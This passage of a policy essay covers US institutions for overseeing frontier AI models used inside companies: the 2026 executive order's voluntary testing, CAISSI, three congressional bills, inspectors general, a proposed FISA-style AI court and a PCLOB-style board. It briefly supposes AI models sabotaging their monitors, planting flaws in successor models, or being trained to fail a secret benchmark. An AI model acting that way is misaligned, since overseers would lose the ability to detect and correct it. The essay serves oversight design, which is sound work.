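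Under the voluntary program, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered. The developer can then give officials access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and help them choose which outside organizations get early access.

That access lasts up to 30 days, counted back from the date when the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners," the organizations that get it before the public does. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model because of its unexpected hacking ability and shared a preview with 150 cyber defenders. Under the order, the government could have had the model up to 30 days before those defenders did. But a company that plans to keep a model to itself has no sharing date to count back from. Its staff could use the model for a year to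 write code or train a successor, and the government's access period would never start.

A company could still volunteer an internal model, since it may ask about models "under development," but officials would then measure only the danger from hacking. A model that hacks poorly but does excellent AI research could fall below the threshold, even though its research skill is what would let it plant flaws in its successor.

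Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't cite the section to make a company wait for permission, but Congress could still require licensing, and officials could still rely on some other law to do so.

Officials may be stricter in practice than the text requires. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, and the senators who wrote to the White House in August asked what authority officials use to restrict models. If companies do wait for informal approval, they have the burden of a license without the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with one.

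An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying new models, Breaking Defense reported. Voters could at least see who made this choice and why. But a reviewer who finds a serious flaw needs to be able to delay the model, and officials who work for a president with these priorities may hesitate to ask for a delay.

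The NSA has a conflict of interest too. It spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has reasons both to limit a model that finds unknown software flaws and to use it. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years in order to exploit it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An AI company could reasonably ask whether the NSA would keep its model weights secure.

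### From the order to the December deadlines

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

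There is a good reason to keep the test secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. That reason doesn't apply to the program's rules, such as who may examine a company's model and how long they may keep the results. Agencies normally consult the companies they will oversee, but here the companies saw a draft of the rules, while members of Congress were still asking for the text in October.

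On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for tougher oversight. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or release them.

At the end of September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing."

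A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

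Clayton's office has advantages because its staff handle secrets every day and the director can draw on experts from every intelligence agency. But those agencies are also potential users of the models. The director must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but a private company's research may not count as one. Clayton could therefore learn a good deal about unreleased models without having a clear duty to tell Congress.

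The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work, so it should finish around mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it commissioned a report from the president's outside science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." The third area is the most likely to cover what companies do with AI internally.

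The task force also told AI companies to report incidents in which models misbehave. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned in a statement quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that want government contracts or favorable treatment have reason to comply, but Congress has passed no law requiring them to report incidents to the task force. Without a legal penalty, companies will probably report incidents that outsiders would discover anyway, such as a break-in at another company, more reliably than incidents known only to their own staff.

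In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the September accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
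| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The companies agreed to these dates about two months after the task force began, which shows how quickly the executive can get results. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, who may start work a month before the company's minimum standards exist. Since the standards are internal, the auditor could be checking the company against its own rules. An outside auditor with full access could still find serious problems in internal models, but the published commitments don't specify what access the auditors will get or whether the government will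 see their reports.

### Who controls CAISSI

The government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Until this autumn it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the center, and gives Commerce only a consulting role in the classified benchmark. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) notes that the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

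The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At roughly $250,000 per employee, that would pay for about forty people and leave nothing for computing. An AI company can spend more than $10 million on one training run. A draft bill from June 2026 would have raised the center's budget to $100 million and given it special hiring powers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

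The center's leadership has been unstable. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has since also served as acting director. ABC News also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

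The White House is meanwhile becoming more involved in running the center. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, described its informal reporting to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters also reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. These accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources, but they come from different people and are consistent.

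Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. But with publication stopped, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone had.

Supporters of the move reply that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce showed why the center's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. This argument is serious because even a technically excellent warning does no good if it reaches an official without the power to act on it, and few people in Washington will defend a unit this small in a budget dispute.

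But the center can keep publishing as it gains influence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration belongs to the Transportation Department, and the president can dismiss its head at will, yet it crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, so drivers and carmakers can see if a rating looks wrong. CAISSI couldn't publish everything it learns about secret models, but it could report how many it tested, what it tested for and whether the developers fixed the problems. If White House officials prevented even that, the center's influence would depend entirely on their goodwill.

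### Three bills that would create a regulator

The three frontier AI bills under consideration in December 2026 would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what the government decides.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
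|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main federal control | Evaluations, without binding safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards, with power to block |
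| Timing of the check | Risk reports cover internal use (July version) | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill on July 23 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reports. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that grew out of an outline in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

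The July version of FRONTIER shows how a system of private testers might work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an under secretary of commerce who would license and oversee the verification organizations. The government could draw on specialists it could not hire at federal salaries, and a verifier that went easy on a developer would risk its license. But Commerce would need staff skilled enough to notice when a verifier was too lenient. Congress faced a similar problem when the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts, collapsed in 2001. It created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

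In September, Schiff had endorsed a more intrusive idea, calling "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would give the government a clear chance to refuse, but it applies at release. Like the executive order, it leaves open what happens to a model that a company never plans to release.

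Direct government testing has support outside Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make frontier models pass an assessment by private firms. It says that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by a new private industry. It also warns that such a requirement would bind labs only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. With $10 million in funding, CAISI might not be able to keep up.

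The SAFE AI Act fits internal deployment best. Its evaluators would work inside the company and test models before the company used them internally. Their presence helps with systems that change every day and have no launch date. An evaluator who saw engineers give a model new permissions could ask for a new test without waiting for the company to decide that the change was large enough to report. However, inspectors who spend years at one company may come to share its outlook, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at a plant.

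The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this could amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research, which happens almost entirely out of public view. A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The center would then study the subject before anyone had to decide whether to limit it.

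Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might not have a staff of evaluators who could tell which models to halt.

A regulator that reads secret files also needs rules on confidentiality, reports to Congress and appeals. The July version of FRONTIER would have let developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers would also have had to send the under secretary separate reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents. The deadline for reporting incidents was 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive reports. Sharing reports with the states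 would make it harder for one administration to bury a warning, but more people could leak it.

The Government Accountability Office would have reported to Congress each year on the verifiers' independence. The federal attorney general and the participating states could have sought penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a serious sum even for a large developer if a violation lasted for months.

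Some protections would apply to any Commerce regulator unless Congress overrode them. The Trade Secrets Act would forbid its employees to disclose what they learned. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company could ask a court to overturn a final decision to block its model, and the agency would have to show that it had acted lawfully and with good reason. The public could not challenge a secret decision to let a model proceed, because they would not know about it. A bill would therefore have to require the agency to report approvals as well as refusals to a cleared committee.

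Putting the regulator in Commerce makes some of this easier. The Senate confirms the department's secretary, and committees can question them. Lutnick, for example, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17 amid the inquiry into Nvidia's chip sales. But the president can dismiss a Commerce secretary at any time, and the department's main job is to help American companies grow. An AI regulator there could face the same complaint as the old Atomic Energy Commission, that it promoted the industry it was supposed to regulate.

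### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are the executive branch's main internal check. Congress set up most of the system in the Inspector General Act of 1978, and there are now more than seventy inspectors general. Each works inside the agency they investigate, has a right to see its records, and can subpoena documents from outsiders. Inspectors general report their findings to both the agency head and Congress. If one warns of a particularly serious problem, the agency head must pass the warning to Congress within seven days.

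Inspectors general have uncovered abuses that no outsider could have found. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had misused national security letters, which demand customer records from companies without a judge's approval. Agents had also sent phone companies more than 700 letters claiming an emergency, sometimes when there was none. The customers could not have complained, because they didn't know that the FBI had their records.

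In AI oversight, an inspector general could find out whether an official had softened a test result, whether staff had leaked a company's secrets, or whether testers had done the work they reported. But the inspector general would not oversee the companies themselves. If an agency had no right to examine an internal model, its inspector general could report the problem but could not grant the agency that right.

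The president can dismiss the inspectors general of the major departments. The law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to each case. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without meeting either requirement. Eight sued, including Robert Storch, whose office had covered the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs. She reasoned that the president could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

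The ruling left the notice rule standing but showed that a president faces little consequence for breaking it. Career staff can keep an office running after its head leaves, but they may be slower to open an inquiry that could embarrass the White House. Congress could write stronger protection into an AI law, though the Supreme Court's decisions on dismissing board members may limit that protection.

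An inspector general's reach also depends on where the work is done. The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine CAISSI, and the intelligence community's can examine Clayton's office, but no inspector general covers the White House. If Kratsios and Cairncross direct the center's leaders, the Commerce inspector general could read the instructions the center received but would have no right to the White House records that explain them.

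## The case for judges: a court modeled on the FISA court

A president can dismiss an agency head or an inspector general, but not a federal judge. Under Article III of the Constitution, judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and Congress may not cut their pay. An AI court could combine that protection with the methods the FISA court has developed over more than four decades.

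Judges would have a smaller role under the Center for American Progress plan, in which courts would review a restriction only after the executive had imposed it. A court modeled on the FISA court would act earlier, because a company would need a judge's permission before it began certain internal work. The evidence on how such a court might perform comes from judicial oversight of surveillance.

### What judges could add

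Life tenure matters most when a judge angers the president. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the FISA court, later clashed with President Trump over an immigration case. Trump said Boasberg should be impeached, and Chief Justice John Roberts issued a statement defending the judge. Boasberg was still chief judge of the federal district court in Washington in March 2026 (MLex, 2026).

A judge who receives a final application must also grant or deny it, whereas a committee chair can decline to hold a hearing and an agency can leave a file open for months. A FISA court judge who denies an application must give written reasons, and the denial comes before the surveillance starts.

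Courts have long handled business secrets. In patent and trade-secret cases, judges seal documents and limit which of the other side's lawyers and experts may read them. They can fine or jail people who disobey their orders. Backpage refused to comply with a Senate subpoena until the Senate went to a judge, so a committee investigating a reluctant AI company might well end up in court anyway.

AI companies might prefer a judge to an official, since companies have fought surveillance orders in secret before the FISA court. Yahoo refused to comply with government directives in 2007 and lost its case the next year. In 2022 another company, whose name is still classified, persuaded the court to modify a directive, and the appeals court upheld the ruling. The June executive order gives AI developers no comparable right to a hearing.

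A court modeled on the FISA court would be weakest on democratic accountability. The Chief Justice alone picks the FISA court's judges, and the Senate does not vote on the assignment. In 2013, ten of the court's eleven judges had been appointed to the federal bench by Republican presidents. Congress could spread the choice among the chief judges of the regional appeals courts, but voters who disliked an AI court's rulings still could not replace its judges and could only press Congress to change the law.

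### How the FISA court handles a request

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court) has 11 judges. All are sitting federal district judges, so a president has already nominated each of them and the Senate has confirmed them. They serve part-time for up to seven years and must come from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits.

When the FBI wants to monitor a suspected spy's email account, the Justice Department must normally submit a draft application to the FISA court at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One judge is on duty each week, and the court's staff don't reveal which one until after the drafts are due, so the government can't wait for a sympathetic judge.

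A staff lawyer, called a legal advisor, checks the draft application against the statute and often questions the government about it. The advisor then writes the judge an analysis that points out any weaknesses. The judge may be ready to approve the application as it stands, or may ask for more facts, call a hearing, propose conditions or signal a refusal. After learning the judge's view, the government can revise the application, withdraw it or file a final version.

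To approve this kind of surveillance, the judge must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in the facts, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the account or about to use it.

The judge usually hears only the government's side, in a proceeding called ex parte. Judges issue ordinary search warrants the same way, because a suspect who heard about the request could destroy the evidence. Since 2015 the FISA court has had a pool of outside lawyers and technical experts with security clearances. It must appoint one as an amicus, or friend of the court, when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate.

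The court has used this power sparingly. By the end of 2023 it had appointed amici 29 times, never in a case about an individual surveillance request, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide from a privacy advocacy group. In 2024 Congress made an amicus the norm in the court's yearly reviews of large surveillance programs. But it also limited all amici to the issues the court assigns, so they have no right to raise other problems they notice. In July 2024, for example, the court asked its amici whether a new limit on FBI searches applied to data that agencies had collected under older approvals, according to ODNI.

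If the court refuses a request, the government can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. Higher courts seldom review approvals, because the target doesn't know about the order and an amicus can't appeal.

The court also approves whole programs. Section 702 of the surveillance law let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an order for each target. Each year the government submitted its rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the messages, and a judge decided whether the rules complied with the statute and the Constitution. If they didn't, the government had 30 days to fix them or stop collecting. The court says it has made substantive changes to every Section 702 application since 2015.

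The FISA court became a different institution when it began reviewing surveillance programs. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) describes a court that mostly granted warrants until 2001. By then it had issued more than 14,000 orders and one public opinion. Since then its judges have had to apply old statutes to new technology and deal with agencies that broke the court's orders or misinformed it. An AI court would probably face a similar mix of work from the start.

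The 2024 law also lets Congress observe the court. Two dozen people, including the Gang of Eight and the leaders of both Judiciary committees, may attend its hearings or send staff instead. In The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency*, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, warned that visitors would miss the exchanges over drafts, in which the government removes much of what a judge might reject. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, expected more benefit from the law's requirement that transcripts go to the committees, where many more members can read them.

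### What the approval figures show

From 1979 through 2012, the government reported almost 34,000 surveillance applications and 11 denials, and many critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its recent record can look just as one-sided. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, of which 250 sought electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight.

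The same letter gives a second count, based on the drafts. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 as written, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. Both counts are accurate. The government had usually made the changes the judge wanted before it filed a final application, so the count of final applications doesn't show those objections.

The second count comes from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which must publish such figures every year. The table covers requests for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The 2023 figures are the court's published two-year total minus that office's 2024 numbers.

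| Year | Requests | Modified | Denied in part or in full | Share modified or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 329 | 71 | 14 | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

Boasberg made the same argument in March 2026. He said the court was no rubber stamp and that judges required changes to about 20 percent of applications before approving them. The official counts show a somewhat higher share. He said judges ask questions such as "How do we know that this wasn't an innocent contact?"

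These figures refute the claim that judges sign whatever they receive, but they don't show how much the changes mattered. An order counts as modified whether the judge adds a reporting requirement or rewrites the description of the target. The figures also leave out cases in which the government added facts at the court's request and the judge then signed the original order, which the court says happens regularly.

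A court could approve nearly every application because it is lax, or because it is strict and the applicant is careful. One way to tell which is to compare a sample of drafts with the final orders and see what the judges took out. Two other tests are whether judges ever refuse something the government badly wants, and whether the facts in approved applications match the underlying files when an auditor checks. There is some evidence on the last two tests, and it points in opposite directions.

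In January 2025 the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. ODNI (2025) explains that the government had to show probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place or facility under surveillance. The judge appointed an amicus and found that the government had not shown this. The Justice Department gave the opinion to congressional committees within 45 days, and a redacted version came out in July. In 2011 the court had also found that part of the NSA's internet collection violated the Constitution, because the agency was gathering more than 50,000 purely domestic messages a year without adequate safeguards.

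The judge who rejected the FBI's technique was not acting as a rubber stamp. But the judge was applying a statute to new facts, which is what judges do best. Deciding whether an AI model might sabotage the software that monitors it, by contrast, requires experiments that few lawyers could design or evaluate.

### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page advised Trump's 2016 campaign and had done business in Russia. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI obtained four consecutive orders to monitor him, each from a different judge. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications.

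One omission was that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had told it about some of his dealings with Russians. When a colleague asked about this, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say Page was "not a source" for the CIA, and he later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the orders, so an applicant can mislead a court this badly without a political motive.

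The missing facts were in the FBI's files, so the judges could not have found the problem by reading the applications more carefully. In December 2019 the court ordered the government to explain under oath how it would make its applications accurate. Horowitz then checked 25 other applications against their supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them, although the Justice Department judged nearly all of these minor. The FBI could not produce the files for another four applications.

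The best evidence against relying on a court that hears only one side comes from *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, by the law professor Peter Margulies (2021), which describes a paradox. The court is supposed to make the FBI and the Justice Department more careful, but it can do so only if they give it accurate information. Margulies proposes a public advocate to argue against the government, a technology expert working for the court, and a fresh review of requests by senior officials.

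Congress has adopted part of the remedy. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists the 2024 law's changes. Every application must now be certified as accurate and complete, and must include any information the applicant knows of that might help the target's case. The same judge must generally handle all requests to extend surveillance of a particular American. Employees who deliberately mislead the court face mandatory discipline.

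Even so, the court gets much of its information from the agencies. The Brennan Center for Justice describes a "filtering" tool that let the FBI search Section 702 data without counting or tracking searches about Americans. Justice Department reviewers discovered the tool in August 2024, and the public learned of it from a March 2025 court opinion.

An AI company would have at least as much opportunity to mislead a judge as the FBI had. It would choose which tests to run and how to summarize the results, and it would lose time and money if the judge refused approval. METR needed answers to more than two dozen questions to assess one section of one company's risk report, and a staff lawyer would not know to ask most of them.

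An AI court could require a senior executive to swear that an application includes every test result that counts against it. It could also send its own technical examiner to compare a random sample of the company's claims with the raw records. The oath would deter deliberate lies, and the examiner could catch both lies and honest mistakes.

### Who controls publication

A judge's written reasons do little for the public if they stay secret. According to Donohue, only six of the court's opinions were public by 2012, but 88 were by early 2021. Much of the growth followed a 2015 law requiring the government to publish significant legal interpretations. The 2024 law added a 180-day deadline for reviewing what can be released, and at first the executive roughly met it. ODNI (2025) released the court's March 2025 opinion on Section 702 that September.

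The next year's opinion is still secret. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge renewed the Section 702 program but objected to agencies' filtering tools, and that the Justice Department decided to appeal. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) describes the complaint that agencies used the tools to narrow their results without running a formal search for a person, which let them escape oversight.

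The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the FISA court opinion to be released by May 15. The administration ignored the request, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office. The 180-day statutory deadline to declassify the opinion passed on September 13, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). EPIC sued to obtain the opinion on November 24.

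Section 702 expired on June 12, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the program can continue under the March order for up to a year from that order's date. Because of the delay, voters who want to know whether Congress should revive the law can't read the ruling that keeps the program running. Jay Clayton, who also leads the administration's AI task force, is responsible for releasing it.

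An AI court could avoid some of this. Although the executive decides what stays classified, judges decide what stays sealed in an ordinary trade-secret case. If an application to the court consisted mostly of company secrets, Congress could let the judge choose what to publish after hearing the company's objections.

Writing a public version of the court's opinions would still be hard. In 2013 the FISA court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that summaries of its opinions would lose legal and technical detail and might mislead readers. The Federation of American Scientists' *FISA Court Says It Cannot Easily Summarize Opinions* also reports his objection that the legal analysis was often "inextricably intertwined" with secret facts. But Walton agreed to encourage his colleagues to consider structuring opinions so that officials could release parts of them, and an AI court could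 do this from the start.

### What an AI court would need

In surveillance cases, the government applies to the court for permission to intrude on somebody else. In the most direct AI version, the company would apply for permission to use its own model, and the government would oppose the request or stay silent. Alternatively, the company could notify an agency of its plans, and the agency would have to ask a judge if it wanted to stop them. Requiring the company to apply protects better against a passive government, because the work can't begin until a judge agrees.

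Congress would also have to define which acts require the court's permission. A court could not rule on every change to a model, so Congress might require permission only when a company gives a model a new power, such as the ability to launch a large training run without a person's approval. If six companies each made ten such requests a year, the court would receive 60, compared with the 257 that the FISA court received in 2025.

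For routine changes, the yearly review of Section 702 is a better precedent than the individual warrant. A company would submit its rules for internal use, covering which powers a model may have, which tests must come first and when staff must shut it down. A judge would approve the rules for a year, and the company would have to report every violation. The court would also need inspectors, because an organization can formally follow approved rules while its staff work around them, as the FBI's filtering tool shows.

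Probable cause would be a poor standard for AI because it concerns whether something is probably true now, such as whether a suspect works for a foreign government, while a judge overseeing AI would have to predict what a model might do. The FISA court already applies other standards to some requests. Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* notes that the court need not find probable cause to approve devices that record the numbers a phone dials, though the government must certify that the information is relevant to an investigation. If a company's own certification were enough for an AI court, the judge would have little to do.

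Judges make predictions in other fields. In merger cases, they decide whether a deal is likely to reduce competition, after hearing rival economists and reading confidential business plans. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Experts disagreed about how much the article would help another country build one. Warren blocked publication because wrongly allowing it could be catastrophic, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

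The *Progressive* case shows why the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the standard. When experts can't settle a question, the side that has to prove its case loses. Judges might refuse many of the most capable models if companies had to prove them safe, but would approve nearly all of them if the government had to prove them dangerous. Congress should assign the burden openly in the statute, since the choice depends on how much risk the public will accept.

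The law would also need to say who argues against the company. If an agency opposed the request, the judge would hear both sides, which seldom happens in the FISA court. But an agency that wanted to use the model itself might agree with the company, and then nobody would argue for caution. A permanent public advocate could make that case. EPIC's account of the weaknesses of amici suggests that the advocate's powers should include a right to take part in at least some cases, full access to the relevant records and a way to seek an appeal. The advocate would also need help from engineers.

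The judges would too. At the same event as Boasberg, another federal judge, Allison Burroughs, said the law "never has kept up, and it never will keep up" with technology. FISA court judges serve part-time and otherwise hear ordinary cases. A technical examiner of the kind Margulies proposes could explain the evidence to them, and Britain already gives its surveillance judges a panel of technical advisers. But judges might simply defer to the examiner, who would then hold much of the court's power without its protections.

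### Is approving research a job for a court?

Article III allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies," which roughly means real legal disputes. Critics of the FISA court have argued that a hearing with one party is not a dispute, but courts have repeatedly rejected this argument. In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the FISA court decides an Article III case even when it reviews a whole Section 702 program.

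That precedent may not cover AI. Judges have approved searches without hearing the other side since the country's founding, because a search intrudes on someone's rights and the Constitution often requires a warrant. A company that asks permission to train a model on its own computers isn't searching anyone. Its request looks more like a license application, which an agency would normally handle.

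The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1930. Congress had let a court in Washington revise the Federal Radio Commission's decisions on broadcasting licenses, and that court ordered better terms for a station owned by General Electric. The Supreme Court declined to review the order because it considered the lower court to have acted as an administrator rather than decided a judicial case. Congress then limited the lower court to reviewing legal questions and whether the commission had evidence for its findings, and the Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1933. A judge who decided from scratch whether a model was safe enough to use would be doing something close to what the Supreme Court regarded as administration.

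Defenders of an AI court could point to *Tutun v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court held that an immigrant's petition for citizenship was a judicial case. The government had a right to oppose the petition, and the judge had to apply fixed legal requirements. Proceedings under an AI law with clear criteria and a permanent opponent might also qualify. But a petition for citizenship mostly concerns facts about the applicant's past, while deciding whether an AI system is "safe enough" involves a policy judgment, so companies would have a serious constitutional argument against the court.

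Congress could avoid the problem by creating a court outside Article III, as it did with the U.S. Tax Court. Such a court could probably take on licensing work, but its judges would not have life tenure. Tax Court judges serve 15-year terms, and the president can remove them for neglect or misconduct. They have more job security than an agency head, but giving up life tenure removes much of the reason for choosing judges.

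Inspections are a more promising task for an Article III court. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer turns them away. They can get one without evidence of a violation, by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. Congress could let an AI court issue similar warrants. Inspectors could then examine internal models on a regular schedule, and a judge could check that officials weren't singling out a company for political reasons.

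Congress could model a process for stopping dangerous AI work on merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal from closing must generally persuade a judge. An AI version would be an ordinary court case, with the agency and the company both represented. But the judge could act only if the agency sued, so a president who wanted faster development could prevent cases by telling the agency not to sue. Congress could give a second body the right to sue, but it could not appoint that body's members, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people whom Congress appoints may not bring suits to enforce federal law on the public's behalf.

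## The case for experts: an independent board modeled on the PCLOB

Judges can rule only on the requests that reach them, and they depend on others to explain the technology. A board of experts could choose what to investigate and assess the technical answers itself. The obvious American model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), whose members read the secret files of counterterrorism programs and publish as much as they can. Its reports are among the most detailed public accounts of American surveillance. But the board lost its power to issue them in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three of its four members.

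### What experts could add

Congress can require board members to know the subject, which it doesn't do for its own committees or for federal judges. The law on the PCLOB requires the president to choose members for their professional qualifications and expertise in privacy and civil liberties, without regard to party. A law on AI could reserve seats for people who have trained large models or searched them for hidden flaws.

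PCLOB members serve staggered six-year terms, so a new president should inherit some of a predecessor's appointees. The terms are also long enough for members to learn a difficult subject.

No more than three of the board's five members may belong to the same party. If members of both parties read the same secret files and agree, outsiders have some reason to believe them. If they disagree, the minority can publish its own view and readers can compare the arguments, whereas an agency with a single head gives the public one account.

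A board can also help the other overseers. In a 2025 court brief, members of Congress described the PCLOB as critical to their oversight of Section 702 surveillance. Few committees have the staff to review a whole program in as much depth as the board can.

A board that can't give orders may still influence what others do. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, can only make recommendations, but regulators and companies have adopted more than 80 percent of them. Plane crashes are public, though, and an airline that ignores the investigators may lose passengers. An AI company would face less pressure over a model that the public didn't know existed.

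### How the PCLOB works

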